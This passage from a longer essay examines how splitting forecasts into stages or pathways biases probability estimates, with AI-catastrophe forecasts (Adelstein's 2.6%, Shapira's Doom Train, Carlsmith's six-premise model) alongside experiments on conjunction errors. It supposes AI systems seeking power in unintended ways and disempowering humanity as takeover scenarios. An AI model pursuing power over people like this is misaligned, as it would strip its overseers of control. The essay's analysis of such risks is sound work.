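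The chain rule is still correct, a point the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made with a joke about people who commit a fallacy by treating a true equation as false. Byrnes thinks that Yudkowsky has identified two real mistakes, treating optional stages as necessary and failing to condition properly, but that many readers remember only the fallacy's name and object to any argument with several stages. Before estimating each stage, he suggests imagining a world where the earlier stages have happened and asking what one would have learned there.

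### Kaufman's defence of a long list

Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that a future civilisation can revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and given each a probability. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that every probability was already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, as a footnote in the original post explained. For example, the probability of the cryonics organisation going out of business applied only to futures in which society had not collapsed first. Kaufman had also tried to imagine what those futures would be like. A civilisation able to scan a frozen brain would probably have cheap computers, so Kaufman gave little weight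 to the possibility that simulating the brain would be too expensive.

But Kaufman agreed that nobody can fully absorb a series of imagined surprises, and called this a good reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why the task is so demanding. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to consider explanations like this one for each of about 30 probabilities to condition properly.

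Kaufman's reply therefore answers the accusation that the probabilities were unconditional, but they may still have been adjusted too little for the conditions. For any long chain, a statement that all the probabilities are conditional clarifies what the forecaster was trying to estimate, but doesn't show how good the estimates are.

### Routes that skip a stage

Multiplying the stages gives the probability that all of them happen. If the outcome can happen without one of them, its probability is higher. Provided that the last stage is the outcome itself, the relationship is exact:

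P(outcome) = P(all stages) / P(all stages given the outcome)

Suppose the stages multiply to 5%. If 90% of the cases where the outcome happens pass through every stage, the true probability is 5.6%. If only half do, it is 10%. Yudkowsky says leaving out the other routes did not play a critical role in Silver's forecast. Kaufman says the same about cryonics, because the obvious alternative, reviving the frozen body instead of scanning the brain, seemed to have less than a 0.1% chance of success.

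*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people generally worry too much about alternative routes and too little about correlation between stages. Its main example is Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise report on AI takeover. A catastrophe could skip any combination of the premises, but according to the post, most of those combinations are unlikely. The larger danger is that one underlying belief affects the answers at several stages. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in AI abilities may think both that it will be hard to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and that a system with other goals could take over. If the first belief proves right, the forecaster should become more confident in the second, but may not notice the connection.

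The size of the two errors depends on the case. In the safeguards example, ignoring correlation made the estimate 5.7 times too low. Leaving out alternative routes would cause as large an error only if fewer than one in five disasters passed through all the listed stages. A list that missed that many disasters would be very poor, so the post is probably right about models whose stages are close to necessary. Its argument is weaker for models that describe a single scenario in detail.

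The post's numerical evidence is thin. It comes from the answers that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for each premise. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave higher answers on one premise also gave higher answers on the other. But the pairs are not independent of one another, and the post says readers should put almost no trust in the result.

Correlation across reviewers is also different from correlation within one reviewer's beliefs. Pessimists may give high answers throughout and optimists low ones, even if everyone conditions perfectly, and this pattern matters to anyone who combines the answers. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% at all six stages and another gives 30%. Their totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average 26.6%. An analyst who instead averages their answers at each stage and then multiplies gets 4.7%, making the same mistake as the forecaster who never updated.

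The argument also concerns trust in other people. A trader who bets against the market on three companies and loses each time should hesitate before betting against it again, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated. Likewise, if a sceptic imagines that the first three stages of an AI catastrophe have happened, the people who predicted them deserve more trust about the fourth. This is a good point, because a sceptic who considers only the technical details of the fourth stage will miss it. The post supports it with a theorem that idealised reasoners learn to trust a simple process whose statements keep turning out true. But the theorem describes what happens as the number of statements grows without limit, so it gives little guidance on how much to trust someone after three.

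### Answers that drift toward 50%

Finally, Yudkowsky complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then about an 80% chance of winning the convention. Without the markets, those probabilities might have sounded overconfident, especially to people who had read about the dangers of overconfidence. But someone who won't give probabilities this high can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

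A stage is a yes-or-no question, so the pull toward equal shares found in experiments on partition dependence would also draw answers toward 50%. To illustrate the effect, suppose that a forecaster's underlying belief in an outcome is 5%, that the model divides it into n equally likely stages, and that each answer moves a quarter of the way to 50%. The belief about each stage is 0.05^(1/n), and the total is:

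(0.75 × 0.05^(1/n) + 0.25 × 0.5)ⁿ

| Number of stages | Belief about each stage | Answer for each stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 22% | 29% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 47% | 48% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 61% | 58% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 78% | 71% | 1.6% |

The strength of the pull is invented, so only the pattern matters. The forecaster believes the probability is 5% in every row, but the total with one stage is ten times the total with twelve. As stages are added, the total falls from above 5% to below it.

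The reason is that the pull raises any stage below 50% and lowers any stage above it. Dividing an outcome more finely makes each stage more likely, so at some point the stages cross 50% and the bias changes direction. For equal stages and an outcome with probability P, this happens when:

n = log₂(1/P)

For a belief of 5%, the crossing point is 4.3 stages, so four stages push the total up slightly and five push it down. The crossing point is 6.6 stages for a belief of 1% and about 10 for a belief of 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies most strongly to fairly likely outcomes. Someone who believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 would probably give too high an answer in a six-stage model.

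Unequal stages can change the direction of the bias too. Suppose that five of six stages are certain and the sixth has a 5% chance, so the true total is 5%. With the same pull, the certain stages get 87.5% each and the doubtful one gets 16%, for a total of 8.3%. The six equal stages in the table gave 3.8%. An analyst therefore has to know how the doubt is spread across the stages, as well as how many there are, to tell which way the bias goes.

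How much a very long chain lowers an estimate depends on how far people pull near-certain probabilities toward 50%. If a forecaster has a 90% belief in an outcome and the model divides it into 12 equal stages, each stage should be given 99.1%. If each answer is pulled a quarter of the way toward 50%, it becomes 87%, and the total falls to 18%. In Suleymanov's formula, which pulls less strongly on extreme probabilities, each answer would be 96% and the total 65% (with λ at 0.7). Both totals are too low, but only the first would make a likely event seem unlikely. For the 5% belief, however, both formulas give 1.6% with 12 stages.

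One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no evidence that this error happened often, and worried more about people who are overconfident in crude models. Both problems can occur in the same estimate, because underconfident answers at each stage, too close to 50%, can multiply to an overconfident product, too close to zero. Telling people to be less sure at every stage could then make the final estimate more extreme.

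Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic has a reason to list more stages. Kaufman denied being one. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he accepted that his first version had a related problem, with so many categories of "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of ruining the plan. He later removed steps that were very likely to succeed and took most of the probability out of "other". Adding many such categories can lower an estimate without anyone intending it, because each small allowance for the unknown looks reasonable on its own.

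### Forecasters who multiply

The strongest practical defence of multi-stage estimates is that successful forecasters use them. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large research project on forecasting, recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody seemed to consider it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, but those forecasters answered many questions with near-term outcomes, so they could have noticed if their chains kept giving estimates that were too low, whereas people forecasting AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

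Kaufman's example is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. He says that multiplying the rates for each step works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure each rate by counting how many people who reached one step went on to the next. People who have opened an account are more interested than people who only visited, so the measured rate already includes the updating that forecasters find hard. Although funnels are good evidence that the arithmetic works, they are therefore weak evidence about stages that people can only imagine.

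Kaufman also says that listing the steps makes people think through a process they might otherwise judge by a vague impression, and that it protects them from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their plans to go more smoothly than they do. He thinks Yudkowsky gave two examples of the method failing, the Trump forecast and the cryonics estimate, and would need many more to show that it does harm in general.

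That seems right, and the cryonics estimate hardly counts as a failure, because nobody knows the correct answer. *Multiple stages of fallacy* is sympathetic to Yudkowsky and expects multi-stage estimates to be systematically low, but reports finding no good evidence that they have been. The case for a downward bias consists of plausible mechanisms, some laboratory support for them, and a well-known election forecast that went wrong. This is enough to justify checking a low multi-stage estimate carefully, but not raising every such estimate by a standard amount.

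### The dispute over a 2.6% chance of AI doom

A recent exchange shows how hard it can be to tell whether an estimate suffers from these errors. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability, assuming the others had failed.

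| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 2.6%. Adelstein considers even that alarmingly high, and worse than the risk of dying in a car accident.

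Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate contains all three errors that Yudkowsky identified. Adelstein had anticipated this objection. He agreed that people can make anything look improbable with enough stages and enough false modesty, but said that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the ones before. He also argued that the Trump case was different because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas an AI that is misaligned and has escaped notice might still be unable to defeat humanity.

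Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful and that Adelstein avoids the most obvious mistakes. His best objection concerns the two stages about alignment. Adelstein expects more sophisticated methods to work partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can train it in many environments. But this stage applies only if ordinary training, which already includes reinforcement learning, has failed. Adelstein seems to have counted the same reasons for hope twice.

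Harms asks why the two stages are separate. Together they imply a 91% chance that some alignment method works, because the chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If Adelstein would also say 91% when asked a single question about alignment, splitting the question doesn't change the overall estimate. If he would say 70%, as he did for each stage, the overall estimate rises to 8.6%.

The next stage raises a similar problem. Harms says a near miss would save humanity only if the AI did something frightening and people noticed, united to stop it, won, and then banned the technology more or less permanently. Harms uses a calculation from Adelstein's own review to point out that five steps at 80% each come to only about one in three, well below Adelstein's 60%.

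This estimate is partly a joke at Adelstein's expense, but it also has multiple stages, so Yudkowsky's warnings apply to it too. People who had noticed the danger and united against it would be more likely than usual to win. The 80% figures are round numbers that nobody estimated separately. Multiplying five 80% answers does not show that 60% is too high, though Harms may still be right that it is.

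| Version of the estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| Adelstein's own figures | 2.6% |
| Sophisticated methods have a 50% chance of working once ordinary training has failed | 4.3% |
| A near miss leads to a lasting shutdown with a chance of one in three | 4.4% |
| One stage for all alignment methods, with a 70% chance that some method works | 8.6% |
| One alignment stage at 70%, and a lasting shutdown at one in three | 14.5% |

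A reader could make any of these changes without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Making both changes in the last row gives a total more than five times Adelstein's.

The charge of middling answers is less convincing. Three of Adelstein's stages (30%, 30% and 40%) are below one half, so a pull toward 50% would have raised them. If each answer had moved a tenth of the way to 50%, the underlying beliefs would multiply to 2.4%, slightly less than the total he published. Harms objects more generally to Adelstein's suggestion that forecasters should take "the outside view" at every step, judging from a broad class of cases instead of the details. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year like 2093. Over a hundred years, that modest-looking answer compounds to a 63% chance of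 extinction, which is a very strong claim.

Harms points to several alternative routes: people misusing a superintelligence, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and humans gradually losing control without any attack. Adelstein had considered misuse, and put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so by his own numbers most of the danger lies outside the five stages. The 2.6% is a legitimate answer to a question about misaligned AI, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate of the total risk from AI. This case is also an exception to the LessWrong post's view that alternative routes matter little.

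Part of the disagreement is about which probability to estimate. The book's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so Harms would prefer two stages, one for whether anyone builds it and one for whether things go well if they do. He thinks anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom in the second stage is overconfident or uninformed. Removing Adelstein's first stage raises Adelstein's estimate from 2.6% to 2.9%. But Harms would also count a shutdown after a near miss as part of whether anyone builds superintelligence, since the book calls for a ban. Without either stage, Adelstein's figures give 7.2%, which is above Harms's threshold. The two still disagree strongly about alignment, but less than the gap between 2.6% and near-certain doom suggests.

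A commenter noted that Adelstein had probably used "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name of one training method, as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms later agreed that much of his criticism of that stage might therefore not apply. If anything, the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if more methods have already failed by the end of the second stage, fewer remain to justify 70% in the third.

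Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, had also challenged the estimate in a debate with Adelstein, released in February 2026 as *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. In a comment on Harms's post, Shapira said he had warned Adelstein about the multiple-stage fallacy but had not managed to identify what was wrong with the individual stages. The useful criticisms of the estimate came from examining what Adelstein had assumed at each stage.

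A much longer chain, also from Shapira, did not produce a low estimate. His "Doom Train" lists 11 claims that would each let someone reject the case for AI doom, such as that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity. Doom requires all 11 to be false. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* works through the list and arrives at 42.2%, up from 37.5% a year earlier. It dismisses several of the claims as never having been plausible, which keeps those stages close to 100%. The geometric average of the stages, meaning the single probability that would give the same total if repeated at every stage, is about 92%, compared with 48% in Adelstein's model.

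The year before, the same author had published a final estimate of 3.38%. The 11 stages had given 37.5%, but the author thought this seemed far too high and cut it by a factor of 11 to allow for considerations outside the model, including the failure of past predictions of doom and the lower estimates of superforecasters. The later post calls most of those adjustments a mistake, but still gives superforecasters' estimates a 60% weight, which lowers the result from 42.2% to the 17.42% in the title.

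## Lists of pathways and detailed scenarios: how an estimate can be pushed up

The structure of a model can also make a catastrophe look too likely. People often overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, and multiplying the probabilities of its stages then brings the estimate down toward the right answer. With a list of alternative pathways, small overestimates for each pathway can add up to a large one for the total. In studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts who explored many possible futures gave them probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

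### Seven draws from a bag

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between gambles that depended on a single event and gambles that depended on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on anchoring gives an example, in which the player puts each marble back before drawing again:

| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
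| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to one red in seven tries, which is the reverse of how likely the gambles were to win. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to that of its components, which is 90% per draw for seven reds in a row and 10% per draw for one red in seven tries.

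If this carries over to AI, people who judge a catastrophe as a whole will overestimate its probability when it requires seven likely stages, and multiplying the probabilities of the stages will correct the error. They will underestimate it when any of seven unlikely pathways could lead to it, so listing the pathways should raise their estimate, and the increase would be justified. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for calculating probabilities instead of judging them intuitively than for either side's view of AI risk.

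It is also a weak guide to the size of the error. A choice shows which gamble someone thought was better, but not by how much, and the gambles differed by only two percentage points, so a wrong choice cost almost nothing. People also knew the chance of each draw, whereas a forecaster has to guess the chance of each stage.

### The bank teller and the diplomats

Ten years later, Tversky and Kahneman described a more famous error, which they called the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

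Students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question to rule this out.

| Version of the question | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| The same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
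| Choose which statement to bet $10 on | 56% |
| The nine-point scale, for graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that misreading explains some of the original result, but most people still made the error when the wording ruled that reading out. Physicians also tended to judge that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath, a typical symptom, than to have partial paralysis. Their average error rate across five such problems was 91%. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 physicians how they had read the question, and 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

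However, Costello and Watts (2017) note in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that the fallacy occurs at rates of 80% or more for some events and very rarely for others. When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. For the error to be common, the added detail has to fit the story or help explain the outcome. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the error when the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age.

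Risk scenarios contain causes that help explain an outcome. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The table also includes a question about floods that they asked students. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that suits very small probabilities.

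| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: Russia invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people tend to answer an easier question, which is how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a diplomatic break, and that high conditional probability makes the whole story feel likely even if an invasion was improbable. In a model with stages, the forecaster estimates the two probabilities separately and multiplies them. A forecaster who gives the invasion 1% and a break after an invasion 20% gets 0.2% for the story.

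But the experiment cannot show which group was wrong. The analysts who answered 0.14% may have estimated too low because they did not think of Poland. Similarly, a vivid account of an AI takeover may persuade readers to accept too high a probability, or it may show them a route to disaster that they had missed when they gave a low one.

### Boxes of marbles

Researchers can tell which estimates are wrong only if they know the true probabilities. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) report in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that hundreds of studies had compared people's answers with the rules of probability, but very few had compared them with the true probabilities. They showed 29 students in Basel five boxes of marbles, some solid and some striped. The students watched 40 draws from each box, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from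 one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once. They went through this whole procedure twice.

Estimates for single draws were only 3 or 4 percentage points too high on average. Estimates for pairs were 18 points too high in the first round and 17 in the second. Watching more draws helped the students rank the pairs correctly but did not reduce the overestimation. A formula that fits most of the students' answers better than multiplication is a weighted average:

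judged P(A and B) = 0.8 × lower probability + 0.2 × higher probability

For draws with chances of 50% and 80%, it gives 56%, when the correct joint probability is 40%. In a second experiment, people overestimated less when memory aids kept the single probabilities available. A risk model with stages does something similar, since it shows the forecaster the component probabilities and multiplies them.

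This is good evidence that stages can correct an upward error, but the same data show that nearly certain stages still produce the downward error Yudkowsky described, and that very unlikely stages produce an upward one. In two of the boxes, 95% of the marbles were solid. Students' estimates of the chance of drawing a solid marble from these boxes averaged 83% and 82%, which multiply to a 68% chance of two solid marbles, when the true chance is 90%. Their estimates for a striped marble, which had a true chance of 5% in each box, averaged 24% and 27%. These multiply to about 6.5% for two striped marbles, when the true chance is 0.25%.

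The case for using stages to correct an estimate also depends on what was being estimated. Someone who has read a detailed AI takeover story and gives it 20% has judged the chance that several things all happen, and working through the steps will probably lower the figure. An estimate of 20% for "an AI catastrophe" covers the outcome however it comes about. The person giving it may have imagined one vivid scenario, or may be allowing for many that they could not describe. In the second case, breaking up a single scenario does not test their estimate.

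### The multiple-stage argument in reverse

Yudkowsky's argument also works in reverse. Anyone who wants an event to look likely can list many ways it could happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each, so that every estimate seems moderate but the total is large.

Suppose that a forecaster's underlying belief in a catastrophe is 5%, spread over n equally likely and independent pathways. For each pathway the forecaster answers a yes-or-no question, and each answer moves a quarter of the way to 50%, the same pull as in the example with stages. The belief about each pathway is p = 1 − 0.95^(1/n), and the total is:

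1 − (1 − (0.75 × p + 0.25 × 0.5))ⁿ

| Number of pathways | Belief about each | Answer for each | Total | Total with Suleymanov's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 14% | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 13% | 51% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 13% | 75% | 22% |

With five pathways, a 5% belief becomes a 50% estimate. Dividing an unlikely event into more pathways moves the probability of each one further below 50%, so the bias is always upward. This differs from stages, where the bias changes direction once each stage is more likely than not.

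Real answers about rare events probably move less than this, since many experts are willing to answer 1% or less. The last column therefore uses Suleymanov's formula with λ at 0.7, which raises the probabilities of rare events less. The total for five pathways is then 18%, compared with 11% for a single question. The five-pathway total is still more than three times the forecaster's belief, but nearly half of the excess is already present in the answer to the single question.

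The Basel students' estimates are a reason not to dismiss the stronger pull altogether. They averaged 24% and 27% for a 5% event, above the 16% that a quarter pull would produce. A few students who mixed up the boxes could have raised those averages, and AI experts may respond differently from students guessing about marbles. But the students had just watched the draws, which gave them better evidence than anyone has when estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

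People rarely write out such a calculation. They are more likely to say that AI could go wrong in many ways and treat the number of ways as evidence that the risk is high. This makes the overestimate harder to catch, because critics have no numbers to question.

In *How Not To Predict The Future*, the forecaster Molly Hickman recalls a question from September 2022 about whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She found it easy to keep listing ways he could leave the post, such as dying, being deposed, retiring or taking a different title. The platform's combined forecast was a 94% chance that Xi would stay. Hickman gave 72%, which she later called a bad forecast.

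Small probabilities do not easily combine to give a 28% chance of Xi leaving in under four months. That would take 33 independent possibilities at 1% each, or the four above at about 8% each. Hickman attributes the error to how easy it is to invent new possibilities and how hard it is to judge very unlikely ones. Hickman also treated the possibilities as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be deposed. That simplification did not cause the error, because the formula for independent events gives a slightly low total when the events exclude one another.

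The story is useful because the 72% forecast was far from those of other forecasters, who had access to the same news. A single forecast proves little, and Xi's staying in office does not show that 72% was wrong.

### Experts who imagined too many futures

Tetlock tested a method that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story of how each might happen. Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Bryan Caplan, drawing on Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, reports in Econlib (2006) that an expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes totalled about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

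Tetlock's explanation is that experts took an abstract possibility, the break-up of Canada, and imagined more and more specific versions of it. Quebec might leave, the Maritime provinces might stay with Ontario, and Alberta might consider joining the United States. Each story was vivid and plausible, and the experts found it harder to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. The scenario exercise nevertheless inflated foxes' estimates most, especially those of foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Hedgehogs were better protected because they tended to dismiss odd scenarios.

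The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The Canadian forecasts are weaker evidence of this problem than they seem, because Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so it was not foolish to take a break-up seriously. The 158% total is a mistake whatever happened in Quebec, because exactly one of the outcomes had to occur.

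Breaking an outcome into detailed scenarios can also push up experts' estimates of how likely it was in the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics judge alternatives to past events, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Experts judged how likely peaceful and violent endings had been as the crisis unfolded, and some first broke the violent endings into more specific ones. Tetlock and Lebow found that the more effort experts put into exploring such alternatives, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them.

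They also found that imagining how war could have started partly corrects for knowing that the crisis ended peacefully, which makes war look less likely than it may have seemed at the time. Experts with strong theories and a liking for firm conclusions were quick to deny that history could easily have turned out otherwise. But many experts surprised themselves when they had to think through a particular "what if". Nobody can check how probable war was in 1962, so an excessive total is the only clear sign that the correction has gone too far.

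That sign is usually missing from lists of AI pathways. Tetlock could see that his experts had gone wrong because their list covered every outcome, including the ones in which nothing dramatic happened. Five pathways to an AI catastrophe at 10% each don't violate any rule of probability. In a review of forecasting research, an AI Impacts author recalls answering a series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about different causes of human extinction. The author noticed that the answers were heading past 100% and lowered them all to make room for the last few causes. Had the author stopped partway through the list, the early answers would have stayed too high.

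### When two pathways lead to one catastrophe

A total can be too high even if every answer on the list is right. For two pathways, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

An analyst who only adds the first two terms counts every future with both pathways twice. Five pathways at 10% each could produce very different totals, depending on how they are related:

| Relationship between the five pathways | Chance that at least one happens |
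|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| They all happen together or not at all | 10% |

Some overlap comes from how the branches are defined. If a list has branches for "misuse" and "infrastructure failure", an attack in which criminals use AI to shut down a power grid falls under both. The analyst can remove this kind of overlap by assigning every catastrophe to only one branch, for example according to what went wrong first.

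Overlap from shared causes is harder to remove. Suppose again that an AI developer is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that there are six pathways to disaster. Each has a 30% chance of happening if the developer is careless and a 2% chance if the developer is careful, so the average is 16%. Adding the six averages gives 96%, and the formula for independent pathways gives 65%. The correct figure is 50%, because the disasters tend to occur together when the developer is careless, and a second disaster doesn't raise the chance of having at least one.

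Ignoring a shared cause therefore makes the estimate too high for a list and too low for a chain of stages, but only the list's error is limited by the number of items. The true total for a list is at least the probability of its most likely pathway, so adding up five correct probabilities cannot overstate it more than fivefold. In the example with six safeguards, ignoring the shared cause made the chain's estimate 5.7 times too low, and the error would keep growing with more safeguards. If a long list gives a total that is dozens of times too high, most of the error must come from the individual judgments.

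Published lists of AI pathways often avoid these problems by not calculating a total. Kaj Sotala's 2018 survey of "disjunctive" AI risks describes different ways in which an AI system could become dangerously capable, gain autonomy and acquire enough advantage to do great harm, but it doesn't estimate how probable they are. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's 2017 model of catastrophe from superintelligent AI is a fault tree with both AND and OR gates. They offered it as a foundation for later quantitative work.

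Sotala's survey shows why counting routes can mislead. Suppose that a catastrophe needs one thing to go wrong at each of three points, and that there are three independent ways for this to happen at each point, which makes 27 routes. If each way has a 40% chance, the probability that something goes wrong is 78% at a given point and 48% at all three. Each route has a 6.4% chance on its own, so adding up all 27 gives 173%. The formula for independent pathways still gives 83%, because it ignores the steps that the routes share. A fault tree like Barrett and Baum's can avoid this by including each shared step only once.

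Fault trees still need an assumption about how their branches are related. Jackson and colleagues found that most AI risk models treat their parameters as independent. This assumption lowers the result at AND gates and raises it at OR gates, so its net effect depends on the tree.

### Inflation or discovery

When a list raises an estimate, the forecaster may have learned about a real danger or may only have been influenced by the format. These explanations lead to different predictions, so an experiment could distinguish between them.

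If a list raises estimates through discovery, it should have the largest effect on people who had not thought of its pathways. To test this, researchers could ask experts to write down every route to an AI catastrophe they can think of before showing them the list. Suppose the list includes a financial collapse. If experts who had already written that down raise their estimates, the rise is probably inflation, although a clear description might also have improved their understanding of the pathway. If only the other experts raise their estimates, discovery is the better explanation.

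On this test, Tetlock's result for Canada points toward inflation. The specialists presumably had the least to learn about how Canada might break up, yet they were among the most affected. They may have imagined the scenarios in more convincing detail than anyone else, but that would also be an effect of vividness, not new information.

The car experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues suggests that a list can also correct an estimate that is too low. People who saw the pruned tree gave far too little probability to "other", and naming the starting system and the ignition would have reminded them of faults that do stop cars. Lists may therefore be most helpful when the missing items are common and concrete, and least reliable when each item is a rare event that is easy to embellish.

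Another useful test is to split a familiar pathway. A security expert learns nothing new when "cyberattack" is divided into attacks on power, water and payments, so the total for cyberattacks should stay the same once the analyst allows for overlap. If the total doubles, a similar rise after adding an unfamiliar pathway should not be taken as evidence of newly discovered risk.

Neither test shows whether the higher or the lower estimate is more accurate. To find out, researchers would need questions that resolve soon, like the one about Xi Jinping. They could give some forecasters a list of ways an event might happen, ask others for a single probability, and score both groups over several hundred questions. A good share of the questions would have to be about rare events, because according to the reverse argument, those are where lists reduce accuracy most.

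## The six-premise model of AI takeover: multiplied and direct estimates compared

If multiplying the probabilities of stages pushes estimates down, people who also judge the final outcome directly should usually give it a higher probability than their own stages imply. More than 30 people have used a model that divides AI takeover into six premises, giving a probability for each premise and one for the overall outcome. For most of them, the overall figure matches the product of the premises, but probably because they calculated it that way. The few whose overall figure differed from the product mostly gave a higher one, though some of them seem to have misread the questions.

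### Six premises and a product of 5%

Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the model public in April 2021. In his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimated how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power over people in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

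| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
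| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two to his estimate for takeovers that do not fit all six premises. Those takeovers would then account for between about a sixth and just over a quarter of the total risk.

Using low and high values for each premise, he got overall probabilities ranging from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall probability to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so the rise could have come from one premise (doubling the probability of the fifth to 80% would have been enough), from several, or from a fresh judgment of the whole.

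### Merging six premises into three

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. His report lists three worries that closely match Yudkowsky's. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises as a partial check.

| Shorter premise | Probability |
|---|---|
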